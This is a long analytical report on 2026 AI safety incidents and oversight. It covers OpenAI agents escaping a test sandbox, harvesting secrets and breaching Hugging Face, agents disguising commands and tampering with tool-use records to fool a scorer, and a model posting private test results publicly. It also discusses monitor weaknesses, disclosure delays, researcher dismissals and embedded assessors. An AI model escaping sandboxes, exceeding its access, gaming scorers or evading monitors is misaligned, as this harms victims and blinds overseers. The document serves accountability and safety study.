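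OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a cloud store and kept extending their control over a research cluster. Nobody yet had any reason to connect this with the attack on Hugging Face.

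The attack on Hugging Face was linked to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed that its models were responsible.

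OpenAI took nine days from the first breach to recognise that its agents were probably involved, and one more day to tell the public. It may not have had a legal duty to report the attack. A strict disclosure deadline would have changed little, because nearly all of the delay came before OpenAI recognised its agents' probable involvement. OpenAI also had some luck, because Hugging Face noticed the intruder, kept detailed records and published what it found. A company with a weaker security team might have had no evidence of its own to compare with OpenAI's.

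Once OpenAI knew it had harmed another company, reports quickly reached its leadership. Teams regularly updated executives, and the company briefed the board's Safety and Security Committee on its new controls. Shutting the models down took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had stopped all work involving the prototype's family of models, but on 29 July they had to shut down another version they had since identified.

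The early disclosure also needed correcting. OpenAI first said the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, but METR later concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. A week after its first post, OpenAI added that its models had entered four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. Disclosing early still seems worthwhile, because other companies would have heard about the attack five weeks later if OpenAI had waited for its full technical report.

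### Who examined the reporting failure

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI for the independent investigation. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation process. METR could establish a great deal about what the agents did, but it didn't explain why nobody acted on the May sighting or why on-call staff let the test continue in June.

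The public has only OpenAI's account to answer those questions, and it is incomplete. When the technical report came out, the company was still reviewing how it had responded to the early signals. OpenAI described the sequence of events but didn't explain the decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether the on-call staff lacked information, authority or a clear rule.

OpenAI's planned changes address all three possibilities to some extent. The company is writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Unauthorised coordination between agents is one of the listed triggers, so staff should now have to escalate a sighting like the one in May. Of the five parts of a reporting duty, the plans are still least specific about who must report. The report promises that misbehaviour an employee detects will be "triaged and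 escalated appropriately", but a member of the May team couldn't tell from that whether they personally had to report it, or by when.

### A replay and a live test

In October, OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring on the recorded activity from July. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (the sealed test environment) and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reports. OpenAI believes such an alert would have let responders interrupt the agents well before they reached external services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

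Replaying a known event is an easier test than catching a new one, because OpenAI knew roughly what the monitors needed to find. For its review of the attack, it had tuned its monitors to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved, and the October system may have kept some of that tuning. Diario TI's *OpenAI* points out that the company did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

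The length of the warning also depends on which event it is measured from. In the technical report's timeline, agents reached a public website just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers. An alert half an hour after agents reached the website would have come three days before the breach. OpenAI's figure of more than 30 hours is presumably measured from a later escape, or to an earlier stage of the attack.

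It is harder to judge whether the alert would have stood out. Diario TI reports that the monitoring system has up to four layers. It starts with lightweight detectors, which OpenAI has set to catch as much as possible even if that means more false alarms, and sends suspicious cases to more thorough reviewers. It also passes along a random 5% of the traffic that the detectors don't flag, in case they miss something unfamiliar. These layers should spare people from reading thousands of harmless alerts, but each one can discard a real warning, as the second stage of Anthropic's system apparently did with the deleted computing jobs. A more demanding test would mix unfamiliar incidents with ordinary work and count missed warnings and false alarms.

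Monitors also need accurate records. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool a scorer that they wrongly believed would check how they had found their answers. OpenAI reports that agents tampered with the records of their tool use, but that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two findings are compatible only if they refer to different records or different kinds of tampering. The difference could matter a lot if a later model tries to fool the monitors.

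The September escape, which the monitors caught within 15 minutes, is better evidence because OpenAI did not know about it in advance, so nobody could have tuned the system to catch it. In July, the agents had been reaching the internet for more than a week before the alert that led OpenAI to them. However, September was a single case, and perhaps easier to spot than hundreds of agents working together.

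In September, stopping the run took far longer than detecting the problem, and the replay couldn't test the stopping. On 27 June, people investigated an alert and let the agents continue, and they might have done the same with a faster alert. The newer 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm would probably have made more difference in June than better detection.

### How long other incidents took to surface

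OpenAI took much longer to disclose a less prominent incident. One of its unreleased models ignored an instruction to keep test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* found that OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks later. By then, the company had recorded cases of misbehaviour and withdrawn the model until it had better safeguards, which shows that staff can respond to a warning without outsiders knowing about it.

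The table compares these two cases with three others. A dash means there is no date for when the company found out.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When others heard | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | 10 days |
| OpenAI model posts test results on GitHub | By about 11 May | – | 20 July | At least 10 weeks |
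| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | The government on 10 September | 12 weeks |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | – | 30 July | About 3 months or more for the earliest |
| Google's Gemini | May | – | September, after press reports | At least 3 months |

Meta joined the list in August, but without separate dates for the event, its discovery and its disclosure there is no delay to measure.

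OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack far sooner than companies disclosed the other incidents, but this was also the only case the victim had already made public. Google confirmed the Gemini incident only after journalists had written about it. Five cases are too few to prove that outside pressure speeds up disclosure, and the incidents differed in severity and ease of detection. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, so one company's admission may also prompt others to search their own records.

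In the Medicare case, at least six weeks passed before the company knew about the incident, and then at least ten more days before the Australian government did. A reporting deadline that starts when a company confirms an incident would apply only to the second delay. Shortening the first would take better monitoring, or a duty on employees to report suspicions before they are sure.

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September to make disclosure more routine. The framework is voluntary, and it came with six reports on behaviour the company had observed over the previous six months. A delay like the one over GitHub would clearly miss its targets for simpler cases. But the framework still relies on somebody inside OpenAI noticing the behaviour and reporting it.

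All of these incidents affected something outside the company responsible, so a victim, a journalist or another firm's security team had at least some chance of exposing them. A gain in capability, by contrast, may not be visible to anyone outside the company. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the prototype and found that the more serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data with one another, had risen sharply as training went on. Outsiders had no way of seeing this change, which was in the model's behaviour and not necessarily in its capabilities, and OpenAI itself discovered it only after the attack gave it a reason to look.

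## Outside assessors, and the dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

When a change inside an AI company has no visible effects outside it, outsiders learn of it only if the company lets them look or an employee tells them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after investigating what they had shared with an outside researcher. About six weeks later, it announced that four outside organisations would examine parts of its work.

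### A secret that affects safety

OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its models' architecture, or internal design, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story that Mint republished. An architecture is a trade secret, and it can also determine how well a company can monitor its models. If a model does more of its reasoning internally instead of writing it out, it may be more capable, but OpenAI's monitors have less to read.

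In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve models' written reasoning. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

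By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. He says he then shared a version with Greenblatt after taking out company secrets.

Greenblatt was also helping METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had made Korbak its main technical contact for the investigators. Korbak says he and Greenblatt talked on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal. People at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property hidden from outsiders, while Korbak warned that METR wouldn't get enough access.

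On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he shared the worry that companies might start racing to build models nobody can monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI was investigating the leak.

### Two accounts of the dismissals

In September, OpenAI's security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

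OpenAI says its investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement reprinted by Financial Express, its research leaders described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond anything in the researchers' open letter. They wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, forgave good-faith mistakes, and had supported the researchers' work. The company told the *Journal* that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

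The researchers deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says he heard only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, not what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

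In their letter, the three say they were not The Information's source and that they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Greenblatt also denies giving confidential information to reporters.

Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, but it never did. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes it hard to tell what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

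Outsiders cannot establish who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence and, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gave no more specific reason in its public statement. Nor can outsiders check whether Balesni's authorisation covered the document he shared. The disappearing messages might have cleared the researchers or incriminated them. The timing is also inconclusive, because the dismissals followed both a leak and months of criticism from the researchers.

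Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule about approved channels, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because they were outspoken. To test that, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI treats other employees who discuss work on Signal, a practice Korbak says is common in Silicon Valley. Wang says the three were not the first to leave in suspicious circumstances. OpenAI fired two researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, one of them from a safety team, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, but two episodes in two years don't establish a pattern.

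Korbak says former colleagues have told him they now fear talking to third parties or raising safety concerns. The claim is second-hand and comes from someone in a dispute with the company, but it is plausible. If employees don't know what their colleagues did wrong, the safest course is to avoid outsiders altogether. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep personnel matters private, but it could still explain its rules. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. These would need to cover which channels to use, what information is off limits and who can approve an exception.

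### Anthropic's arrangements

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a developer, with access to some of its systems and staff. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys models. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

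Accenture's independence is doubtful, however. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture may still do competent work, but it would risk a valuable commercial relationship by publishing a damaging report.

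In mid-October, Anthropic announced a second arrangement with METR, which doesn't have comparable business with the company that it could lose. METR's staff get "employee-like access", including hardware, office space and internal tools. Anthropic told its employees to share information with them, except in some categories, such as model architectures, that it considers especially likely to leak.

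That exception covers the subject of the OpenAI dispute. If an Anthropic engineer thought a new architecture would make a model's reasoning harder to read, they could not explain why to METR without breaking the rule. METR might notice the effect on its own, since a model that writes down less of its reasoning leaves shorter records, but possibly not until after Anthropic had committed to the design.

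Size is another limitation. METR's team has six people, according to comments from security professionals collected by Global Security Mag. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, one of those professionals, argues that such a team will spend most of its time keeping up with the documents, and points out that large banks host whole teams of resident examiners. The team is still larger than in METR's first assessment at Anthropic, which involved one person for three weeks.

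### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. The table compares these four arrangements with Anthropic's two. A dash marks a detail missing from the cited announcements and coverage.

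| Assessor | Staff | Duration | Scope | Access to people | Redactions | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | – | Internal tools and systems | Employees may share information outside the excluded categories | – | – |
| Accenture at Anthropic | – | – | Training, and how Anthropic builds and deploys models | May speak with staff | – | Reporting standards unsettled in October |
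| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI could tell | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Two reports |
| METR at OpenAI | – | – | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | Confidential information | Findings, after redaction |
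| Transluce at OpenAI | – | 6 weeks | Quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Intellectual property and other non-public information | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | – | Models' internal activity during training | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

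Apollo Research has the most detailed brief. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says it will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting oversight, whether tests can provoke models into subverting it, whether models have done so during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will see training data and models' rewards and written reasoning, and can question versions of a model saved partway through training. An outsider testing only a finished model could not determine whether training rewards subversion.

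OpenAI can withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. METR had less protection under an earlier agreement, which required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve METR's post about the results of its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

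METR may set its own priorities within a single training run. It had wanted to do more, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's proposal "envisions a broad survey of misalignment". OpenAI has agreed in principle to a second METR assessment of its monitoring, but they have not yet settled the scope.

Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce can publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It is doing the work unpaid, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends.

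Goodfire's arrangement is the hardest to call an independent assessment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to fix problems. The AI newsletter thezvi compares this to contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's interpretability experts can still help OpenAI, but the public has less reason to treat their work as a check on the company.

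### What Altman promised

On 12 September, Altman said outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". OpenAI's November agreements don't provide it, and Transluce says explicitly that its own agreement doesn't. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

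The magazine Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say on much of the investigation and sets different terms for each assessor. The magazine also reports that METR's summer investigation began with an invitation for only two days, which OpenAI extended twice.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says it must balance access against security and confidentiality, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. ITPro reports that OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White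 House accord of September, which calls for independent assessments of safety controls. The agreements may well satisfy the accord while falling short of what Altman promised.

The restriction on conversations could be more serious than the lack of Slack access. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The publication rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be wrong and outsiders can misunderstand them. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

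Suppose an engineer knows that a monitor was switched off for a week and wants an assessor to look into it. Unless OpenAI has already approved the engineer, the company will learn that the engineer has contacted the assessor before the assessor hears the details. After the October dismissals, the engineer might reasonably decide to say nothing. Employees would have a safer route if they could speak to assessors in confidence. The assessors would then check each claim before publishing it.

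Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for "employee-equivalent access" in September, seven weeks before Apollo's own pilot was announced. Apollo presumably decided that four months of partial access was better than none. But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. This could leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it.

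### What an assessor needs, and for how long

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines employee-like access more precisely than Altman did. It says assessors should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. The company should grant requests for further access unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it should tell the assessors that reason.

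Their best evidence for working on site comes from METR's three weeks at Anthropic. METR found that changing one setting in an agent's software environment could make the monitoring system misclassify the agent's traffic and become much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An assessor querying the model from outside would probably never have found it. In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, METR and Redwood could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

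The paper treats the duration and timing of an assessment as separate choices. A company can invite assessors for a fixed period, extend their stay as needed or host them continuously. It can also choose the dates itself or agree to visits that are regular, triggered by events or unannounced. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. OpenAI's six-week and four-month pilots are much more limited. If the company discovered a training method the week after the assessors left, the method would get no outside scrutiny until the company invited them back.

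The main drawbacks of using outside assessors are leaks, legal exposure and the staff time required. Assessors inside a building overhear things, and employees may tell them more in conversation than in a formal written answer. Charnock and colleagues suggest controls that other industries already use, such as company-managed devices and a period during which assessors may not join a competitor. They argue that strong restrictions could make an assessor less likely than an ordinary employee to carry secrets to a rival, since employees can often change jobs freely.

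Some of the protections they discuss for companies could undermine an assessment. One is an exit clause, which could let a developer withdraw before the assessors publish. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company abandon an assessment as soon as it went badly. If companies want such a clause, the assessor should at least be free to announce when a company uses it.

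### Where a warning goes

An assessor who finds something alarming needs to know whom to tell, and a quarterly report is too slow. Charnock and colleagues list four options: no formal escalation procedure, or escalation to a senior employee responsible for safety, to an independent oversight body such as the board, or to a government.

A senior employee can act fastest, since they can order a training run to stop the same day. They also know the systems well enough to recognise a misread log. But they work for the chief executive, and the assessor may be criticising decisions they made themselves. At Meta, the executive who supervises risk assessments also runs the lab. Charnock and colleagues recommend making a designated employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the company's response. The company would then publish which recommendations it intends to adopt.

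Boards are further removed from a launch and can overrule the executives who want it. They are also slower, depend on management for much of their information, and may lack members who can judge a technical warning. A board could settle a month-long argument about whether a model needs stronger safeguards, but it would be a poor first contact for an attack in progress. Charnock and colleagues would send serious or unresolved concerns to the board, and name OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as suitable bodies.

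The agreement between Transluce and OpenAI includes part of this route. Disagreements over access or redactions go to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can approach the committee directly if that isn't enough. The announcement sets no deadlines and describes no separate procedure for an urgent finding about a model, although Transluce could presumably take one directly to the committee.

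Governments have powers that executives and boards lack, and no stake in the company's launch dates. However, an assessor who reports to a government could lose the staff's trust. If any remark might reach a regulator, managers are likely to give the assessor less access, and lawyers are likely to vet more conversations. The government also has to keep the information secret and employ people who understand it. Charnock and colleagues recommend escalation to government for particularly serious or unresolved concerns that other mechanisms have failed to address, and expect this practice to develop as embedded assessment matures.

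Even without a duty to tell the government, an assessor's notes can end up in court. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. They worry that voluntary assessments could expose well-intentioned companies to legal risks that others avoid by keeping assessors out. If the law required every frontier developer to host assessors, companies could no longer avoid the risks this way, but they might offer only the access the law required.

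### Clean teams and clean rooms

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest that companies share some information with only part of an audit team, on site and under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. In company mergers, a group like this is called a clean team. It may work in a clean room, a physical or digital space that logs access and prevents anyone from removing material. Rival companies considering a merger use clean rooms to examine each other's sensitive information, so that neither can exploit it if the deal falls through.

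Anthropic could use this method for the architectures it withholds from METR. Two of METR's six people could study a new design in a locked room and work out whether it would weaken monitoring. They could then tell their colleagues which tests to run without describing the design. The arrangement would also let employees explain an architectural concern to someone outside the company without leaking it.

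The rest of the team and the public would have to trust those two, because nobody else could check their reasoning. If they disagreed with the company about what the evidence meant, they couldn't publish the details that might prove them right, so they would need a way to reach someone with clearance and authority, such as a board committee. Two people are also easier to pressure than six, and more likely to miss something. A clean team should therefore include people with different expertise, and the assessor should choose them, subject to security checks by the company.

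Brundage and colleagues also propose using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. This is risky. METR had to delegate much of its Hugging Face analysis to AI agents, and Greenblatt wrote that their outputs were often missing key details, wrong or overconfident. Automated summaries also omitted warnings in Anthropic's test with planted saboteurs. An auditor who relied on a summary would need to inspect at least a sample of the originals, so a clean team would still be necessary.

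### Access and independence

Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance. The first level is the best of current practice. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second level, they see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. The highest level would let them rule out significant deception by the company, but the methods for the top two levels don't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

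OpenAI's agreements give assessors some second-level access, but their scope is narrow. As thezvi points out, none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo might establish that a model's reasoning is readable without checking whether the Safety Advisory Group saw the evidence before employees began using the model. The board can't assume that somebody has checked this just because OpenAI has outside assessors.

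A company's internal audit department usually checks whether the company follows its own rules. Its staff are employees who typically report to the board instead of to the managers they examine. They can have permanent access to every restricted project, and they learn over years how the company works. They also depend on it for their salaries and careers. An outside assessor works for another employer, but sees less and may lose access after a critical report.

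A company could use both internal auditors and outside assessors. The auditors could follow secret projects from the start and tell the assessors where to look, while the assessors could check whether management had pressured the auditors. The auditors would need written permission to share their concerns with the assessors and protection from dismissal by the executives they audit, for example a rule that only the board can remove them.

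## Release deadlines and the safety teams

A company can make a safety researcher's work ineffective without dismissing anyone, by scheduling a launch too soon for proper tests or giving the computing power to other teams. Staff and outside testers have accused OpenAI of both since 2024. In 2026, though, the company stopped training runs and dropped a planned release over safety problems.

### From months of testing to days

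Competition was already affecting OpenAI's launch dates in 2022. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, officials had considered releasing a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of a similar project at Anthropic and told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

GPT-4 got about six months of testing. The *Financial Times* reported that by April 2025 OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to assess its newest models, and that some testers had less than a week for the reasoning model o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work.

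OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation does save time, since software can run thousands of known test questions overnight, but it doesn't help much with a capability that nobody has thought to test for. In the sandbagging game, the human blue team ran out of time before it could try its most effective method on one of the five models.

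The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 had followed a similar pattern. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into about a week and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The testers may have completed every test, but they would have had great difficulty moving the date over a bad result.

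In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported the same complaint from outside evaluators. Some said they had days to test a model when they used to have weeks. They often shared a single connection to it, with usage caps that made large tests impossible. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to the arrangement being voluntary, because evaluators who depend on a company for access "have to stay on their good side". Evaluators who demand more time may therefore not be invited back.

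Some evaluators want to test models during training instead of just before release. That would give them more time and let them catch dangers that appear before launch, as the Hugging Face attack did. A company under pressure could still cut those tests short, but fewer customers and journalists would be waiting for a particular date.

Labs do sometimes postpone launches. In July 2025, a week before OpenAI was due to release an open model, whose weights anyone could download, it postponed the launch indefinitely. Sam Altman said the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that it couldn't recall the weights once they were released. The executive leading the project also wanted a model OpenAI could be proud of in every respect, so safety may not have been the only reason.

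### The Superalignment team's computing power

OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

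*Fortune* reported that month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never got close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. The promise was vague, and OpenAI could have met it by providing most of the computing power in the later years, but closing the team after ten months ruled that out. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research groups, and Altman agreed with Leike that there was a lot more to do.

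This team's closure shows that a separate team's independence is of little use if it has to compete with product teams for resources that the same executives hand out. It doesn't show that OpenAI overruled a safety finding, because the team did long-term research and had no launch to approve.

In June 2024, nine current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024). They also objected to agreements that barred departing staff from criticising the company. In February 2026, at least four senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publicly quit within a week, including the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma. Their reasons varied, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). A resignation can draw attention to a problem, but the company also loses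 someone who could have objected to the next launch.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A company can protect its safety staff from some of this pressure by promising to stop under certain conditions. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that developers set risk thresholds, commit to safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause development or deployment if those safeguards weren't in place. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included such a pledge from 2023. Version 3.0 removed it in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

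Anthropic justified this by arguing that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. *Semafor* reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* that the change suggested methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models' capabilities. He also feared that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually with no single moment that triggers an alarm. Critics' other main worry was that every company could use Anthropic's argument. If each one waits for a clear lead before it will consider pausing, at most one of them will ever have to consider it.

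The argument has some force, because a unilateral pause of a year could well give the lead to a company with worse safeguards. But the old pledge also covered short pauses, such as two weeks to repair a test environment, which are much less likely to have that effect. The change also leaves employees who think the safeguards are inadequate without a rule to cite, much as happened at xAI after it dropped its numerical limits.

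### What prompted the delays of 2026

Six months later, OpenAI paused some of its work without waiting for its rivals. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that the pause came days after Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it too had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

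The table sets out what came first in each of that year's main delays.

| Delay | What came first | What the company held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | An outside incident: the Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's limits on Astra | An internal finding: early cyber test results | Work that didn't meet new security rules, and parts of the release | Rollout began four weeks later |
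| Anthropic's summer pause | Probably an outside incident: its models' breaches of three organisations | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | An internal finding: an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | An internal finding: poor results in alignment tests | A release expected in October | Cancelled; a successor followed seven weeks later |

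The summer pause began right after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided which types of work could safely resume. The company says meeting the new standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when OpenAI declared Astra ready for release on 1 September.

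News reports disagree about what led to the September pause. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, places it after OpenAI's disclosure that agents had accessed government websites without permission. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* links it to the agent that reached the chatbot. The dates favour the second explanation. Training restarted on 1 October, and ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days, so it began on the day of the chatbot incident, several days before the public announcement.

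During this pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack its own research environments. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet, including previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their sandboxes. OpenAI fixed these before it restarted training. It had already tightened the same environments after the July attack, but the red team still had more to find, and this time it could search while the most important training runs were on hold until the results were in.

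OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that internal testing can stop a scheduled launch without a victim or journalist first exposing the problem. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the model was due in October, but testing found problems with safety, alignment and how it handled tasks without authorisation. Beaumont attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. The model had become more persistent, which makes it more useful but also more likely to push past a limit.

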